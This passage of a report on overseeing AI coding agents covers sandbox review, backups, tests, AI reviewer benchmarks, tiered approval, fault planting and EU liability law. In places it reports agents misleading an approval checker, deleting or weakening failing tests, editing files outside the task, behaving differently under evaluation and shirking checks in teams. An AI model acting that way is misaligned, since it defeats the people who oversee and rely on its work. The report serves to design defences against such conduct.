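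Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect such a system ever to provide guarantees. Auto-review is not meant to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review does not protect anything valuable that an agent can change inside the sandbox, including a live database that someone has connected to it.

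Because each of these controls can fail, a company also needs backups that its agents cannot delete. It can keep them in a separate account that no agent has credentials for, and block everyone from deleting them for a fixed period. It also has to practice restoring them, since an untested backup may not work. A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, is easier to use, but it would expire if an agent deleted a rarely used archive on Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday.

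Restoring a backup cannot undo a customer list leak or a completed payment. To limit such harm, the web shop has to restrict the agent's access in advance, for example by giving it a test payment account that moves no money and capping any real refunds it can issue.

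## Whether automated checks can replace the human reviewer

Automated checks can replace a human reviewer for small changes where little can go wrong, and they already find many faults that people miss. They do worse when a fault depends on something the code does not state, such as who is allowed to open an invoice. Adding more checks also helps less than a company might expect, because different checks often miss the same faults.

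### Tests

Most tests are unit tests, which each run one small piece of code. They are fast, but all of them can pass while the feature as a whole is broken. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three other kinds for agents' work:

- **End-to-end tests** go through a whole task as a customer would, for example by logging in, finding an invoice and downloading it. A feature that does not work can hardly pass, and the test can record which step failed.
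- **Property tests** start from a rule that must always hold, such as "an account balance can never become negative". A program then generates thousands of inputs to try to break the rule.
- **Differential tests** give the old and new versions of a program the same inputs and report any difference. They suit a rewrite that should leave behavior unchanged.

An end-to-end test in which a customer downloads their own invoice would pass despite the missing ownership check. A differential test would have no older invoice page to compare with the new one. A property test would almost certainly catch the fault, but only if someone had stated the rule that no customer can open another customer's invoice, and nobody had.

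Tests also have to be reliable. Osmani warns that if a test sometimes fails for no reason, agents get used to rerunning it instead of fixing the code. And passing tests don't show whether the code works in situations that nobody tested, which was a problem with many of the speed fixes that Qi and colleagues ran.

### Static analysis

A static analysis tool applies the same fixed rules to every code change, from the first of the day to the thousandth. For example, it might trace a customer's text from the web page to the database and raise an alarm if nothing makes the text safe on the way. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) notes that when Google built one early tool, FindBugs, into its review process, developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. Such tools became routine across the industry during the 2010s.

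Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, measured what static analysis adds to an AI reviewer. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks prone to security flaws, and two static analysis scanners counted the flaws. Each model then tried to repair its code. When the models had only the AI reviewer's comments and general security guidance, the repairs reduced the scanners' findings by 42%. When they also saw the scanners' findings, the reduction was 57%, and every model did better.

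Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new kind of finding. After the better repair process, between 65% and 75% of programs had no findings left, depending on the model. Even those programs may be insecure, because the same two scanners guided the repairs and were used to check the results. A flaw that neither scanner has a rule for would go undetected at every stage.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

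An AI reviewer can read the change, the request behind it, and the rest of the codebase. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of how often AI reviewers succeed. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 past changes from 98 popular open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest afterward. The researchers gave an AI reviewer each change, its description and the codebase as it stood at the time. They did not tell it that there was a bug, and they restricted its internet access. The AI reviewer listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges voted on whether any of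 the first five matched the known bug.

| Reviewer | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people caught later | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a small model) | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
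| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |

The best score rose by 24 percentage points between February and July 2026, and newer models have come out since. Claude Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that had escaped the original checks, which is strong evidence that AI review adds something to human review. The researchers examined 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable, so even a perfect reviewer might score only a little over 90%.

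The results were worse on private code, which most companies care more about. On 800 changes from two very large codebases at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the product or how the program behaves when it runs. The difference in how many bugs were visible explained about a fifth of the drop in detection.

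AI reviewers also did worse on changes that were large, mixed several kinds of file, or were meant to fix another bug. They were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones. The reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran any code.

Some failures occurred because the models relied on what the author wrote about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model approved it. Since coding agents usually write their own descriptions and comments, an agent that misunderstood its task could mislead its reviewer in the same way, and a saboteur could do so on purpose.

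### False alarms

The benchmark does not measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the judges checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others may have been real bugs that nobody had noticed, or false alarms. Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the results also cannot show how often an AI reviewer objects to correct code.

The false alarm rate matters because most changes have no serious fault. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 2% of them have one. If an AI reviewer catches 72% of those and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound changes (an invented figure), it will raise 144 correct alarms and 980 false ones. An engineer who finds that about seven in eight alarms are false might soon stop reading them.

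Anthropic reports a much lower rate for its own AI reviewer. According to daily.dev, the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but an engineer who ignores a bad finding may not bother to mark it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company that used automated review. Developers acted on many of the comments, but they also complained about faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close.

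### When Yang and colleagues would keep people

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are not ready to run a software factory alone. Their evidence supports doing without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything more serious, they would use AI reviewers to search more widely for problems and have an accountable person make the final decision.

AI reviewers did better than people on severe bugs and on faults that make a program unreliable, but people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, which is the slow damage that critics of unread code fear most. The researchers advise teams to split up large changes, give AI reviewers written knowledge about the project, and keep testing those reviewers on bugs from the team's own history.

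### Products that review and approve

Companies can already buy most of the tools they would need to develop software without people. Anthropic launched Claude Ship in beta in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, describes three agents. Code Review searches each pull request for bugs. PR Steward repairs failed checks and responds to comments, but leaves approval and merging to the team. Approvals applies a policy file written by the team, and can approve routine changes by itself and hold riskier ones for the people named in the policy. The team can require human approval for sensitive code, and decides whether the change's author can give it.

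Some of the product's limits protect against outsiders. When a developer runs the `/ship` command, Claude by default reads comments only from that developer, people with permission to change the code, and Anthropic's own GitHub app. Osmani explains that if the developer adds another bot, Claude checks that bot's claims against the code. Claude also refuses to commit changes to files that look like secrets or that set rules for agents.

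Anthropic advises teams to start Approvals in "observe mode", in which it posts its decisions without approving anything, and to enforce those decisions once they match the reviewers' own. Agreement with reviewers is a weak test of safety. If reviewers approve 95 of every 100 changes, a program that approved everything would match their decisions 95% of the time. If the reviewers overlooked the missing ownership check, a matching decision would mean that Claude overlooked it too.

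The evidence about results inside Anthropic is also indirect. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests got only a quick skim. After Anthropic adopted the AI reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to InfoQ (2026). This increase shows that the reviewer finds more to discuss, but it doesn't measure the share of faults the reviewer misses. More review also doesn't always settle a change quickly. InfoQ describes a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

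### How AI reviews affect human reviewers

A company could keep its human reviewers and give them an AI review to start from. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 professional developers, who had an average of 11 years of programming experience. They carried out 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs containing 48 planted problems. They did some reviews alone, some with a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4), and some with a review that named every planted problem and that they believed an AI had written.

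The developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They mostly looked at the parts of the code that the AI review mentioned, whereas those who worked alone commented on many different parts. With ChatGPT's help, they found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. They did not feel more confident or save time. Even the review that named every planted problem did not make them faster, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

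GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably point reviewers to more of the serious faults. Newer work suggests that Claude Opus 5 and the original human reviewers would together have caught 82.1% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 50% for the people alone and 71.9% for the AI alone.

But that calculation assumes that reviewers using the AI would still find everything they find without it. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since a reviewer who follows the AI's comments may never reach code that only a person would have questioned. A team could reduce the problem by having the reviewer look at the change before reading the AI's review.

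### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose that two checks each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a fault 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both tend to miss the same faults, the second check adds less. For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation *r* between their misses,

share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each check misses 30% of faulty changes and the correlation between their misses is *r* = 0.5, both checks miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5% of them. Of 200 faulty changes, 39 would get past both checks, compared with 18 if the misses were independent. If the correlation were 1, the second check would catch nothing the first had missed, and 60 would get through.

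Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of *r* for a person and an AI. The original human reviewers missed 50% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If their misses were independent, about 14% of the bugs would have been missed by both. The actual figure was 17.9%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. The estimate leaves out bugs that nobody has found, so the true correlation could be higher. Still, people and AI reviewers seem to miss fairly different bugs, which is a good reason to keep both.

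Combining several AI reviewers reduced missed bugs only slightly. The first five findings from GPT-5.6 Sol alone missed 42.7% of the bugs. Three independent reviewers with that miss rate would all miss a given bug only about 8% of the time. But when the researchers ran Sol three times and had a coordinating agent combine the reviews, the team still missed 39.2%. A team of three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, missed 40.2%. Both teams cost more than three times as much as one reviewer. Asking Sol alone for more comprehensive findings worked better, missing 37.3% at about the same cost as its original review.

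The coordinating agent may have discarded some correct findings, so these figures may exaggerate how often the reviewers missed the same bug. They still show that mixing models was no better than running one model several times. A developer's records suggest otherwise. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. When a second model reviewed changes that Claude had already passed, it found a serious bug in 29 of 51 cases. These cases come from one person, and the count cannot show whether another run of Claude would have found the same bugs.

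Less evidence exists about review by a fresh session of the same model, which the Claude Code team uses. The fresh session does not see the first agent's working history, but it has the same training, and the GPT reviewers in the BOBA study accepted most of their own wrong code. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a second agent that tried to improve the first agent's review raised detection by only about two percentage points. Because that agent worked from the first review, the result may understate the value of a review done from scratch.

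The Selenium case suggests that reviewers can also miss the same problem because they have the same information. All the models read the same false comment, so switching between them did not help. Reviewers may therefore be more independent if they get different information. For example, one agent could write tests from the manager's request without seeing the code, while another tries to break into the running page. A person who knows the shop's customers could decide what each customer should be able to see.

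### Why teams of agents may check less

A pipeline with several agents can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks that included software work, Claude models that behaved safely alone did not always do so in a team. The paper attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

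Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, so adding more reviewers may not make a company's pipeline safe. Making one agent the safety lead did help, as did a shared document of safety requirements. In the web shop, one agent could be responsible for every rule about who may see what, and all the agents could work from a document that includes the rule about invoices. The experiments used only Claude models, so these remedies may not work as well for other models.

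### Flaws that people missed

The strongest argument for automated checks is that human reviewers have missed serious flaws in very widely used software. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws had remained even though anyone could read PHP's code.

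Attackers can use such models too. Word of the PHP flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Within five days, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, though SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. A company that rejects AI review because it is imperfect may therefore leave attackers as the only people who have run a capable model over its code. This argument supports adding AI review much more than removing people, since people still had to judge the reports, repair PHP and persuade website owners to update.

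### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, while the main weakness of tests is that they can try only some. An input of ten bytes has about 10²⁴ possible values, and a machine that tried a million a second would need roughly 38 billion years to try them all. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program checks each step. A persuasive comment cannot mislead this checker, as it can an AI reviewer.

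Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to fix the code before it could complete the proof. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs, had already tested all the libraries heavily.

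EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small test programs that use the libraries will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled programs and assume a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. A company that compiles the same library for another kind of chip, or uses parts of it that the test programs do not reach, does not get the guarantee.

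Within those limits, a proof is better evidence than any human review, and it rules out a large class of dangerous flaws. But it does not show that a program does what its users need. For example, the web shop's invoice page could be proven never to crash and still give every invoice to strangers.

To prove that the page returns an invoice only to the customer it belongs to, the shop would need a specification that states this rule. If an agent wrote the specification from the manager's request, it could leave out the rule just as it did in the code and the test, and the proof would still be valid. A person can read one line about who may open an invoice far more easily than the hundreds of lines of code that enforce it. But that person has to know the business well enough to ask whether a customer's accountant should also have access, and whether an employee who leaves a client company should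 lose it.

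## What oversight would make the claim true

Every check misses some faults, so an organization that wants delegation to be low risk has to decide how much loss it will accept, measure how many faults get through, and limit the damage each one can do. The proof it needs depends on which meaning of "low risk" it uses.

### Conditions a company can test

On the per-change reading, the claim is true if a change from an agent carries no more expected loss than the same change from a person. A company can test this by randomly assigning similar tasks to people and agents and not telling reviewers who did which. Serious faults that reach release are too rare to compare directly. If 3 changes in 1,000 have such a fault, a trial with 1,000 changes from each group would average three faults per group, and chance could easily produce one in one group and five in the other. Faults that careful reviewers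 find before release are about ten times as common, but comparing those would still reveal only a large difference.

The total-loss reading requires that the total loss from a year's changes be no higher than it was before delegation, or no higher than a limit the company set in advance. To test this, the company needs estimates of all four terms in the formula for expected loss.

On the worst-case reading of "low risk", no single failure may cost more than the company can bear. A good record proves little about this, so the company tests it with a drill. Someone uses the agent's account to try to reach customer data, payments and backups, and then a team restores the live system from its backups while someone times them. If the drill shows a route to a ruinous loss, the company does not meet the condition, even if nobody has ever taken that route.

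### The calculation with numbers

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A company makes 20,000 software changes a year, 3% of them have a serious fault, and its checks catch 90% of the faulty changes. That leaves 60 of the 600 faulty changes that get through. At an average loss of $20,000 each, they cost the company $1.2 million a year.

Agents then double the number of changes to 40,000. The code is no worse, so 1,200 changes are faulty, but the reviewers are busier and detection falls to 80%. As a result, 240 faults escape and cost $4.8 million. If detection had stayed at 90%, 120 would have escaped, and the company would have met the per-change condition but not the total-loss one. To return to 60 escapes, it has to catch 95% of the faults.

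The required detection rate rises with the number of changes. A company that catches 90% of faulty changes would need to catch 98% if it made five times as many changes, and over 99% if it made twelve times as many, as Anthropic did. Better code would also help, but at 80% detection the share of changes that are faulty would have to fall from 3% to 0.75%.

The company can instead accept the 240 escapes and make each one cheaper. At an average of $5,000, they would cost $1.2 million, the same as the original 60. This approach can work even when nobody finds the fault in time. Suppose a flaw in the refund code could refund every order from the past year, worth $80 million in total. If the payment provider caps refunds at $100,000 a day, and the company's own code cannot raise that cap, a flaw that goes unnoticed over a three-day weekend loses at most $300,000. The cap prevents the $80 million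 loss, which better detection would only make less likely.

### Three tiers of oversight

The cost of an escaped fault can vary widely around the $20,000 average. Suppose that 30% of the company's changes are to internal prototypes, where an escaped fault costs $1,000, 60% are to ordinary product features, where it costs $4,500, and 10% are to payments or safety-critical code, where it costs $170,000. The average is still $20,000, but the last group accounts for 85% of the expected loss.

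The sensible response is to match the checking to the consequences. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) recommends this for code that people produce by instructing an AI in plain language. At the low end of its scale is an internal tool without sensitive data, and at the high end is code that handles logins, secrets or personal information, or supports critical infrastructure. A program with three tiers could look like this:

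| | Internal prototype | Ordinary product feature | Payments or safety-critical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone | Write, merge and run code in a sandbox with made-up data | Write code and tests, repair failed checks, open a pull request | Draft code in a sandbox, from requirements a person wrote |
| Checks that must pass | Build, basic tests, search for exposed passwords, approved packages only | The same, plus end-to-end tests, static analysis and AI review | The same, plus tests written by people, a simulated attack, and property tests or proofs of the most important rules |
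| Who approves | Nobody for each change, but a named person owns the prototype | One person who knows that part of the program | Two people, one of them a security or safety specialist |
| Release | Named employees only | Employees, then 5% of customers, then everyone | Test accounts, then 1% of customers with a cap on transactions, then slow stages |
| Reversal | Delete it and start again | Turn off the flag and repair any affected data | Return to the old version, which is still running, and correct records by a rehearsed procedure |

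Some safety-critical software cannot follow the release plan in the last column. An insulin pump maker cannot give new code to 1% of patients to see whether it harms them, so it has to replace the early stages with simulators and test equipment.

An oversight program should sort changes into tiers by what the code can reach, ignoring the agent's description of the change. A change that touches two tiers belongs in the stricter one. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, published by the security nonprofit OWASP, warns that agents routinely edit files outside the task and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change overlook those edits. OWASP considers this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. It recommends particular scrutiny of the scripts that build and release software, because they run automatically with high privileges, and of the files that give agents their standing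 instructions. Both belong in the top tier, even if the product is an ordinary one.

The web shop's invoice page also belongs in the top tier, because it controls who can see personal information. Before the agent started work, a person would therefore have to write down that customers may open only their own invoices. They would also have to write a test that requests another customer's invoice. OWASP advises people to write such tests themselves for anything that controls access. It also warns that agents sometimes get a change through by deleting or weakening a failing test, so the build system should flag any pull request that does either.

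The lowest tier is safe only while the software remains a prototype. A tool that ten employees like may soon hold real customer data without a code change to trigger a review. The named owner has to prevent this, and the sandbox should block real data and outside users. To promote the prototype, the team should resubmit all of its code under the rules for the higher tier.

With tiers, the company can put its best checks where a fault costs most. Suppose that after delegation it catches 60% of faults in prototypes, 85% in ordinary features and 98% in the top tier:

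| | Faulty changes | Escaped faults | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 360 | 144 | $144,000 |
| Ordinary features | 720 | 108 | $486,000 |
| Payments and safety-critical code | 120 | 2.4 | $408,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 254 | $1,038,000 |

More faults escape than the 240 in the earlier case, but the expected loss is below the original $1.2 million, and the loss per change falls from $60 to $26. If 98% can't be achieved in the top tier, 95% would be enough as long as caps on payments and data access halved the average loss there. Six top-tier faults would then escape at $85,000 each, and the total expected loss across all tiers would be $1.14 million.

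### Measuring detection

The calculation depends on detection rates that most companies have never measured. The most direct way to measure them is to plant faults. An engineer takes real faults from the company's past, writes them into pull requests that look like normal work, and sends them through the usual checks. A separate control blocks these changes from release even if reviewers approve them. Reviewers know that the company plants faults but not where. The set should include omissions, such as the invoice page's missing check, as well as mistakes visible in the code.

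A small set of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the share of faults the checks catch. If they catch 90 of 100, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, so about 70 to 200 of 1,200 faulty changes could escape. Catching 380 of 400 would narrow the range to between 92% and 97%. To show with 95% confidence that the checks catch at least 98% of faults in the top tier, the company would have to plant about 150 faults there and the checks would have to catch them all.

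Planted faults may make reviewers more attentive, since people are less likely to miss what they see more often. This helps while the program continues, but the measured rate would overstate the share of faults reviewers catch once planting stops. AI reviewers could also distort the result. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that agents may behave differently when evaluated. A planted change should therefore contain nothing that distinguishes it from real work.

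Planted faults can test reviewers only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, the company can pick 1,000 pull requests at random and give each to a second reviewer who cannot see the first one's comments. If the second reviewers find 20 serious faults and the first reviewers had found 16 of them, the first reviewers' detection rate is about 80%. This estimate is too high if both groups tend to miss the same faults, because a fault that both miss is never counted. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a security specialist, is less likely to miss the same faults as the first.

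The third source of evidence is the faults that escaped. To build part of their benchmark, Yang and colleagues took the lines that a bug's repair had changed and looked up which earlier pull request had last touched them. This often points to the wrong change, because the last person to touch the lines may only have reorganized them. An AI model checked 1,168 such matches and judged that the earlier change had introduced the bug in only 736. The method also has nothing to trace when a repair only adds lines, as the repair to the invoice page would, so a person has to investigate those cases.

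For each escaped fault, the company should record the tier, the model, the checks that ran, and the check that should have caught it. Repeated faults that static analysis should have caught need a different remedy from those that only someone who knew the customers could have noticed. Recent months will always look better than they were, because some of their faults have not been found yet.

A new model makes the old measurements unreliable, even if it is better on average. In Surikov's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest flaws left after review and repair. A company should therefore test the whole process with the new model in place. It should run each test several times, because repeated runs of the same task in Surikov's experiment gave the most common verdict only about 81% of the time. Until the new model passes, agents can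 keep using the old one. The company should also replace the planted faults regularly and not let agents see the answers.

### What the oversight costs

Suppose a person takes five hours to write a typical change, but only one hour to describe the task to an AI and correct the result. Delegation then saves four hours, before counting any extra oversight.

In the lowest tier, extra oversight might take six minutes per change, so the company would keep almost all the time it saves by delegating. For an ordinary feature, an hour of extra review still leaves three hours saved. In the top tier, a person might spend an hour and a half writing requirements and an hour writing tests. A second reviewer and a slower first review could add two hours, and a closely watched release another half hour. Together, these steps would take five hours more than the company's oversight of handwritten code, which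 is an hour more than delegation saves. For such work, the company may do better to have people write the code and agents check it for faults.

These figures are invented, but at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, extra review did offset much of the time saved on coding. With the average shift at those firms, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 8 reviewing would spend 4.6 fewer hours coding and 3.4 more reviewing, a net saving of 1.2 hours. Those firms therefore benefited mostly from producing more code and only a little from needing fewer hours.

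Measurement adds a fixed amount of work. If each of 400 planted faults takes three hours to prepare and follow up, each of 1,000 second reviews takes one hour, and the company spends 200 hours on each of four new models, the total is 3,000 hours a year, or four and a half minutes per change if the company makes 40,000 changes. But the precision of the estimate depends on the number of planted faults, not on the size of the company. A firm that makes 500 changes a year would spend six hours per change on the same program, more than the four hours it had saved. Small firms will have to accept a less precise estimate of the detection rate and rely more on limits to the damage a fault can do.

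Computing is cheap by comparison. Claude Opus 5 cost $2.97 per review in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. At that price, reviewing all 40,000 changes would cost about $119,000, less than the cost of 1,200 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Spending more does not always improve detection much. In the same study, greater reasoning effort raised detection from 36% to 57% but cost 23 times as much. Instructions to explore the code more widely raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. Nesbitt, who writes about package security, says agents tolerate friction better than people do. A slow automatic check that makes an agent wait may therefore cost the company less than another approval that interrupts a person.

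### Where official guidance agrees and conflicts

The five countries' agencies are the most cautious. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read strictly, this rules out using agents for the top tier. A looser reading would allow an agent to draft payment code in a sandbox, since the draft has no effect until people approve it. The agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve as well when the stakes are high. They want companies to increase an agent's independence in steps and reduce it after failures. The detection figures would be a good basis for these changes.

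OWASP is stricter about approval. It wants a human owner for every AI-generated change and a developer's explicit approval before each merge, and it does not accept an AI review as a substitute. The lowest tier above would break that rule. A company can defend this exception for code that runs only in a sandbox with invented data, but it should know that it is departing from OWASP's advice. Some open-source projects have similar rules. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

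The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March 2026 that AI-generated code posed intolerable risks for many organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports that the NCSC also urged wider use of automated review and conceded that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make such code safer. In August, the NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents that calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

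The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for secure software development that applies whoever writes the code. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* lists version 1.1 as final, along with a supplement for organizations that develop AI models, which is less useful to a company that only uses coding agents. A draft of the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until January 30, 2026.

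None of this guidance is law, but a contract, an industry regulator's rules or an organization's own policy can make it binding. For example, Defra, the British environment department, requires AI-written code to pass the same security gates as handwritten code.

### What the law requires, and who pays

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and part of it already applies. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. A phone app that the web shop offers its customers would probably be covered, but an ordinary website on its own generally would not.

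Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are using. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*). An online guide, *Cyber Resilience Act*, gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers submit the reports through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a website the agency upgraded on November 4. The European Commission notes that a national team can delay passing the details to other countries in exceptional cases, which may ease a manufacturer's worry that reporting an unrepaired flaw would spread knowledge of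 it.

Manufacturers have these duties whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But a team that has never read its own program may struggle to explain a flaw within 72 hours, so the deadlines are a practical reason to keep someone who understands the top tier. Most of the act's other duties, including secure design, risk assessments and security updates (normally for at least five years), begin on December 11, 2027. The legal publication Lawfare points out that the United States has no general equivalent.

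The new EU Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate people harmed by a defective product. As adopted in 2024, it gives member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The 1985 rules therefore still apply in early December 2026 and will continue to govern older products. Some countries may miss the deadline.

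The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a customer blamed a house fire on an agent's mistake in a heating controller's code, the manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that it had reviewed the code carefully, though its records could help it argue that the code did not cause the fire.

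Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover a business customer's lost sales, and liability for those depends mainly on the contract. It also does not cover a leak of invoices as such, but data protection law does. Under that law, the web shop is responsible to its customers for their data and cannot pass that responsibility to its coding agent.

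The shop could try to recover its losses from the AI supplier, but suppliers' standard terms usually exclude most liability and cap the rest, often at about what the customer paid in a year. It is also unclear whether a court would treat generated code as a component that the AI developer manufactured. For most failures, then, the company that releases the code bears the loss, along with any customers who cannot recover theirs. Insurance or a better contract can shift some of the cost to others, but neither reduces the harm, so neither is a substitute for detection.

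### What a company cannot check for itself

A company can test a model on the company's own work, but those tests cannot establish what the model would do in circumstances they don't cover. Suppose a model writes flawed code only when a task has a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of including that feature. Ordinary customers cannot inspect the training data, and the developers, who can, have not been able to rule out hidden tendencies.

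The company can still choose controls that work even if the model has a hidden harmful tendency. Narrow permissions, payment caps and backups the agent cannot reach limit losses from such a tendency as well as from mistakes. For the top tier, it makes sense to have a model from a different AI developer review the code, alongside static analysis and a person, because a reviewer built on the agent's own model may share its hidden tendency and approve the result. Mixing models did little to help catch ordinary bugs in Yang and colleagues' tests.

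A company can also prefer suppliers that let outside evaluators examine their models and publish results the supplier cannot block. It can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to notify it of serious incidents and any change to the model. The five agencies also recommend automatic rules that reduce an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected, and logs that agents cannot alter.

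OWASP advises recording which tool and model version produced each change, and who approved it. This takes little effort and helps if a problem emerges later. Suppose researchers discover next year that a widely used model writes weaker code for payment systems in certain countries. A company with these records could list every change that model had made to its payment code and recheck those first. Without them, it would have to recheck all 4,000 of the year's top-tier changes, including those that people or other models wrote.
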